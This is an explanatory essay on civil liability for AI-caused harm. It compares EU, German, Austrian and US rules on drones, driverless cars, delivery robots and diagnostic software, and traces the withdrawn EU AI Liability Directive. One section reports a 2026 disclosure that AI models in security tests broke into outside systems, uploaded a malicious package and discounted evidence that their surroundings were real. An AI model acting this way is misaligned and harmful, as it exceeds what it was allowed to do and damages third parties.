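If a delivery drone loses power and falls on a cyclist, she needs to know whether the law treats the drone as an aircraft. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties* explains that EU rules define unmanned aircraft and regulate their design, maintenance and operation, but leave civil liability largely to national law. A 1952 international convention makes operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, but only a few EU countries have joined it, and it mainly concerns aircraft registered abroad.

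In Germany, the cyclist could rely on strict liability for aircraft, because the aviation statute includes unmanned ones. She would not have to show why the drone failed. The Czech rule on means of transport also includes drones, since it covers all aircraft not driven by human power. Geistfeld and colleagues distinguish these solutions from special rules for drones and from general strict liability. In their last category of countries, no specific regime applies and the victim has to prove fault. The size of the drone can matter as much as the place of the accident, since some aviation rules exempt light models.

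Insurance does not fill the gap. An EU regulation of 2004 requires aircraft operators to have insurance but exempts model aircraft lighter than 20 kilograms, without defining a model aircraft. The European Commission considers that commercial drones below that weight still need insurance. But the insurer normally has to pay only if the operator is liable, so the cyclist would normally receive nothing from it if she cannot prove fault in a country that requires it.

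### The United States

Geistfeld found a patchwork of federal and state law. By June 2020, 35 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on self-driving vehicles. Only three states dealt directly with liability after a crash, and only Tennessee had comprehensive rules on liability and insurance. A bill for a national framework had bipartisan support but stalled during the pandemic and the 2020 election. Seven states had statutes that expressly regulated the use of AI. Two of these allowed optometrists to use it in eye assessments if they had enough liability insurance.

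State tort law decides most other cases. According to the European Commission, Geistfeld identified four claims for a person physically injured by AI:

- Against the operator, for carelessly using the system.
- Against the manufacturer, for a defect, if the AI controls how a product physically behaves. If the AI only provides a service, the victim must prove negligence.
- Against the owner, for carelessly entrusting the system to someone who then caused the injury negligently, or in limited circumstances for the user's own negligence.
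- Against the operator, and possibly the owner, under strict liability, if the technology remains abnormally dangerous even when people use it with reasonable care.

The last claim will rarely succeed, since American courts reserve it for activities such as blasting, not ordinary driving. This is the main contrast with Germany, Austria and France, where a pedestrian can claim compensation from the car's keeper without proving fault. In the United States, the pedestrian usually has to prove negligence or sue the manufacturer, and negligence is hard to prove before the industry has developed customs that a court can use as a standard.

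An American victim might need to prove a defect because she has no keeper to sue, but she has some advantages in doing so. American civil courts normally require only that a fact be more likely than not, and discovery rules let her demand the company's internal documents before trial. She may therefore be able to prove a defect that a German victim could not.

In earlier work on driverless cars, Geistfeld separated crashes caused by a malfunction from those in which the system worked as designed. Manufacturers would be strictly liable for malfunctions. Otherwise, liability would depend largely on whether the manufacturer had tested the system adequately and warned buyers about the remaining risk. NYU Law's *Rules of the Road* reports that he found the existing law clearer than many people had assumed.

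In a related case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible in August 2025 for a crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a woman standing at the roadside. The jury put the larger share of the blame on the driver. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when a careless human was at the wheel, but it leaves open how a jury would treat a car that has no driver.

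American lawyers also disagree about whether strict liability would be worth its cost. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues against making commercial AI distributors strictly liable merely because negligence is hard to prove. Many victims already have health insurance, so the companies' liability insurance would often cover the same injuries, making compensation considerably more expensive. The calculation would differ in Austria or Germany, where public insurers pay for most medical treatment and can usually recover the money from whoever is liable.

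### How serious are the gaps?

The comparison shows convincingly that legal differences could change the result of a case, but not how often they do, because Karner and Koch analysed hypothetical accidents. In 2022 the European Commission still knew of no court decisions on the problems they had described, because most of the relevant systems were not yet on the market. Ampovska (2024) found no established court practice in the EU on proof in AI cases.

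Legal experts consulted for a separate study by Deloitte expected AI to add at least €6,500 to lawyers' fees in an Austrian lawsuit, and about €58,000 in the most expensive cases. The losing party normally pays both sides' costs there, so a victim with a modest claim and uncertain evidence might sensibly give up. But the experts had no actual cases to go on, and the wide range of their forecasts reflects that.

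In the Commission's public consultation, 167 of 227 respondents agreed that victims could have difficulty proving their claims when an AI system was opaque and complex. Businesses were more divided, with 35 of 85 agreeing and 24 disagreeing. Respondents chose to take part, so these numbers are better evidence of where interested groups stand than of how courts would decide.

The choice of countries is another limitation. Karner and Koch did not have the budget or time to survey the whole EU, and they started from the German-speaking legal systems they knew best. In those systems, fault claims are relatively difficult to prove and strict liability depends on specific statutes. A comparison that started from France might have made the gaps look smaller. Karner and Koch did not rank the national solutions or recommend new ones.

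In 2022 the Commission proposed to make fault easier to prove in AI cases throughout the EU and to postpone a decision on strict liability, but it later withdrew the proposal, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* recounts.

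## Why does Karner argue for strict liability, and how strong is the case?

Karner treats strict liability as one of three areas of tort law that may have to change because of AI, along with liability for helpers and product liability. Centrum právní komparatistiky's *Odpovědnost za autonomní systémy a umělá inteligence* (2022) lists all three in announcing a lecture he gave in Prague on medical robots, diagnostic systems, automated vehicles and drones. In his 2024 Italian article, *Responsabilità civile e sistemi autonomi*, Karner examines how much legal innovation such machines require and argues against making them legal persons.

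Karner helped write the 2019 report, which recommends strict liability for operators of dangerous technology, but neither the announcement nor the article's abstract commits him to a particular rule. The reasoning for that recommendation comes from the report and from German and Austrian tort theory, and only parts of it can be shown to be Karner's own.

### Harm that careful people still cause

Fault liability requires only reasonable precautions, so the victim bears the risk that remains. As Mayrhofer (2025) explains in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, the German Federal Court of Justice expects people to do what is possible and reasonable, not to prevent every risk. Suppose a supermarket knows that one in 20,000 robot deliveries ends with an injury, however well it maintains the robots. It may reasonably keep using them because they save it money. The injured pedestrian had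 no part in that decision and gets none of the savings.

Product liability covers some of these accidents, but only if the pedestrian can show a defect. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, the volume that contains Karner's chapter on robotics, point out that many risks depend on how and how much a system is used, and can hardly be traced to a defect. They also reject the argument that an operator should not pay for behaviour he could not predict. He created the additional risk by running the system and benefited from using it. The keeper of a car is in the same position when a brake fails without warning.

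This reasoning is much older than AI. Legislators introduced strict liability in the 19th century for steam trains, whose sparks endangered fields and forests, and later extended it to cars, aircraft and nuclear power stations. All of these were dangerous even when used carefully, and each had someone who controlled it and profited from it. The same reasoning easily covers driverless cars. Lohsse and colleagues cite Karner's chapter for the point that German and Austrian law in principle apply the same rules to cars with and without a driver.

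It is harder to show that other AI systems are comparably dangerous. Mayrhofer gives the example of an automated car that meets an unfamiliar road sign abroad. A human driver could stop and ask a pedestrian what it means, but the car may drive on and cause an accident. Changes to a sign that are too small for people to see can also mislead an AI system. Such mistakes show that machines fail in unusual ways, but a lawmaker needs accident figures for each type of machine to tell whether they cause more accidents than people, or worse ones.

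### How Austrian courts extend strict liability

Austrian courts have extended strict liability to dangerous operations that no statute mentions. They did this under § 7 of the civil code, which applies when neither the wording nor the natural sense of a statute decides a case. The court must then consider similar cases that statutes do decide, and the reasons behind related statutes.

The court first identifies the common reason for the existing statutes, such as those on railways, motor vehicles and aircraft, which is an exceptional danger that care cannot remove. It then asks whether the new operation is dangerous in the same way. That kind of operation must be dangerous in general, so an ordinary activity made dangerous only by the circumstances on the day does not qualify. There must also be a gap in the law. If parliament deliberately left slow vehicles out of the traffic statute because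 it considered them harmless, a court cannot add them by analogy.

A driverless truck in a quarry would probably meet this test, but the supermarket's delivery robot might not. If the robot weighs 40 kilograms and travels at 6 kilometres per hour, its kinetic energy is about 56 joules. A cyclist who weighs 95 kilograms with her bicycle and rides at 20 kilometres per hour has about 1,470 joules, and a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres per hour has about 145,000. Austrian law holds the cyclist liable only if she is at fault. A low robot can also trip someone who never saw it, so energy is not the only measure of danger, but an analogy with cars looks weak. Parliament could follow the experts and include delivery robots, but a court would find it much harder to include them by analogy.

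Extending strict liability by analogy also means that operators may learn only after an accident that they were strictly liable and should have bought insurance. Legislation can avoid this, either with a general clause on dangerous activities or with separate rules for each sector. Karner's 2019 chapter deals with that choice, and a comparative paper Karner co-wrote in 2014 covers the Czech rules on sources of special danger. Lohsse and colleagues see advantages in both approaches. A general clause covers new risks at once, but it is hard to draft precisely, and careless wording might impose strict liability for every use of AI on a smartphone. Sector rules are more predictable but always lag behind the technology.

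### Operators, insurers and robot helpers

The experts would make the operator pay, but the victim is compensated only if the operator has the money. Suppose 100 delivery robots cause one serious injury every two years, at a cost of €60,000. A start-up with ten such robots should expect one injury every twenty years, but that injury may bankrupt it. With insurance, the start-up would pay about €3,000 a year, plus the insurer's costs and profit, and the insurer would compensate the victim.

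The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered compulsory insurance more suitable the more frequent or severe the potential harm is, and the less able operators are to pay for it themselves (finding 33). Compensation funds could help victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect on it (finding 34). Insurers have little accident data on new machines, so they may charge high premiums or refuse cover. Where insurance is compulsory, a refusal would keep the machine off the market.

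Liability for helpers, by contrast, can cover machines that are not especially dangerous but do work that people used to do. It matters most where the victim has a contract. An Austrian hospital with a contract to treat a patient is liable for the fault of the staff it uses as if the fault were its own (§ 1313a of the civil code). If the same principle covers a surgical robot, the patient can claim from the hospital without proving that the hospital itself was careless. This is much better for her than the narrow Austrian rule for accidents between strangers.

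Karner wrote the 2020 chapter on medical robots under his own name, and on 5 May 2023 he lectured in Graz on liability for such robots and for AI in medicine.

### Why not make the robot itself liable?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for the damage they caused. The idea has some precedent, since companies are already legal persons that can own property and be sued.

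Karner's 2024 article gives reasons against granting AI systems legal personality, and the experts considered it unnecessary (finding 8). They argued that existing people and companies can and should answer for the harm. In their Illustration 5, a fully autonomous car is liable in place of its operator. The car has no money, so somebody must give it assets or pay its insurance premiums. If the assets are too small, victims will try to claim from the person who benefits from the car. If the car has enough to pay what victims receive under existing rules, its legal personality is a formality.

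The argument is convincing on compensation, and the experts left open other uses of legal personality, such as whether an AI system could sit on a company's board. But their concern about small assets also applies to ordinary companies. The supermarket could put its robots into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing else, and an injured pedestrian would face much the same problem as the victim of the car with no assets. Compulsory insurance would protect both victims.

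### A missed tumour

The experts' risk threshold is harder to apply to software without a physical body than to a moving machine. The analysis of the two software cases here is not Karner's, and he might decide them differently.

In the first case, a hospital uses a program to examine lung scans, and the program misses a tumour. The patient learns of the cancer a year later, when treatment is less likely to work. The harm is serious, but the risk came from the disease. The program failed to reduce that risk, but did not create it in the way a car creates danger.

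That makes strict liability difficult to limit. Even an excellent program misses some tumours, and a hospital that had to pay for every miss would be liable for results that no doctor could have improved on. A careful radiologist who misses the same tumour is not at fault, and the patient receives nothing. Strict liability would also leave causation unresolved, because the patient might have died even with an early diagnosis.

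Liability for helpers seems more suitable here. Under the experts' standard for machine helpers, the hospital would be liable if a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, at least until programs outperform radiologists. The patient may also have a product liability claim against the software's manufacturer. Some will think these claims are not enough. The University of Graz reports that Gregor Christandl, interim director of Karner's former institute, is studying strict liability for high-risk AI as one possible answer to wrong cancer diagnoses.

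### A model that breaks into another company

The second case is real. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

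If the open internet counts as a non-private environment, a model that can break into companies plausibly meets the experts' test for strict liability. The operator would be easy to identify, because Anthropic developed the models and ran the tests.

The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. A hacked company mostly has to pay for an investigation and may lose business while its systems are down. These are purely financial losses, which strict liability rarely covers. For damaged data, the experts proposed liability only in certain situations, for example where someone interferes with property or breaks a criminal law meant to prevent such damage (finding 32). Hacking by a person is normally a crime, but a model cannot commit one, so this part of the finding would help the company only if a court judged the model's behaviour as it would judge a person's.

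On that approach, the companies would have a good argument. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and a human security tester who noticed such evidence and carried on would be careless. The misconfiguration may also have been someone's fault. So the companies might not need strict liability for the break-in itself, although it would spare them a dispute about how Anthropic set up its tests.

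Product liability would help them least, because the new EU directive compensates only individuals, not companies, and a model still being tested internally may not be on the market.

### Wagner's case for the manufacturer

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues in "Robot Liability", a chapter in the same volume as Karner's, that liability should focus on the manufacturer. He thinks it should fall on the party that can do most to make the machine safer. The driver of an ordinary car can prevent many accidents by driving well, but the owner of a driverless car decides little more than when and where it goes. Its manufacturer determines how it behaves in traffic and can correct a mistake in thousands of cars with one update.

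If the owner pays instead, the manufacturer has less reason to improve the car unless the owner or his insurer recovers the money from the manufacturer. That requires a second dispute, with its own lawyers and engineers. The backend operator complicates this further because it will often be the same company as the manufacturer. Wagner later criticised the European Parliament's draft regulation for concentrating on operators.

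This is a serious objection for products sold to private individuals, who cannot inspect or change the software. The best reply is that whoever compensates the victim need not bear the final cost. A pedestrian can usually identify a car's keeper from its number plate, and the keeper's insurer can pay her quickly. The insurer is also better equipped than she is to sue the manufacturer, because it handles many similar accidents and can spread the cost of an expert over all of them. But if insurers rarely sue, perhaps because most claims are small, the manufacturer avoids the cost and Wagner's objection stands.

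His argument is weaker for commercial fleets. A supermarket decides how heavily to load its robots, whether to send them past a school at noon, and how many of them one employee has to watch. A manufacturer could reflect some of these decisions in its price, for instance by charging per kilometre, but it would need to know a lot about the supermarket's business. Unless lawmakers drop the defect requirement, manufacturer liability also doesn't cover accidents that no defect caused.

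Operator and manufacturer liability can coexist, as they already do for cars in Germany and Austria. The practical disagreement is about who should pay first and how easily that party can recover the money.

### Does strict liability discourage safer machines?

Lohsse and colleagues warn against new rules that would discourage companies from selling AI products or customers from buying them. The usual reply is that someone bears the cost of accidents with or without strict liability. If robots injure people at an average cost of €2 per delivery, then without strict liability the victims or their health insurers often pay that €2, and the supermarket's deliveries look cheaper than they are.

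The reply leaves out competition between robots and people. Suppose bicycle couriers cause injuries costing €3 per delivery, but the supermarket has to pay only the €1 that results from carelessness. Under strict liability for robots alone, the supermarket would pay €2 for a robot delivery and €1 for a courier delivery, so it would have a reason to choose couriers even though they cause more harm. The figures are invented, but the problem would arise wherever a machine subject to strict liability replaces a more dangerous person whose employer is liable only for fault.

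Finding 5 in the 2019 report offers a partial answer by calling for similar liability for comparable risks. To apply it, lawmakers would have to compare a machine with the activity it replaces as well as with other machines. They could then leave the safer robot under fault liability or make the supermarket strictly liable for its couriers too. The first option does less for victims, and the second would be a much larger reform than any the experts proposed.

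Caps on damages are a more modest way to limit the burden on new businesses. They make insurance easier to price, but they reduce compensation for the people with the worst injuries.

### From Parliament's draft to the failed directive

The European Parliament adopted the idea of operator liability on 20 October 2020, when it asked the Commission to propose a regulation and supplied a draft. The draft would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, with force majeure as their only real defence, and require them to buy insurance. It would limit damages to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable for fault, but would have to prove they had been careful.

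An annex would list the high-risk systems. An earlier version named drones, highly automated vehicles and robots that clean public places, among others, but the adopted text left the list open. If the list had included delivery robots, the pedestrian in Vienna would have had to prove only that the robot injured her. Otherwise, the supermarket could have defended itself by showing that it had chosen, monitored and maintained the robot properly.

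The Commission did not follow Parliament, and in September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made some facts easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, they would also have had to presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's behaviour. If the pedestrian proved that the supermarket had failed to install a required update, and it was reasonably likely that this had influenced the robot, she might not have had to prove that the missing update made it swerve. But she would still have had to prove the supermarket's fault, unless the court presumed it because the supermarket had withheld evidence, and she would have received nothing if everyone had been careful.

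The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. In a July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems and wanted victims to have a single, clearly identifiable defendant. He had criticised the experts' risk threshold with Episcopo in 2021.

Bertolini would use the definition of high risk in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. Courts would then not have to decide what counts as significant harm. But that definition serves a different purpose. It covers software that selects job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, because such software can violate people's rights, and it may not cover a delivery robot that can break someone's hip. A liability law based on it would probably need its own list of physically dangerous machines.

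No replacement for the withdrawn directive has become law, so the pedestrian's claim against the supermarket still depends on Austrian tort law.
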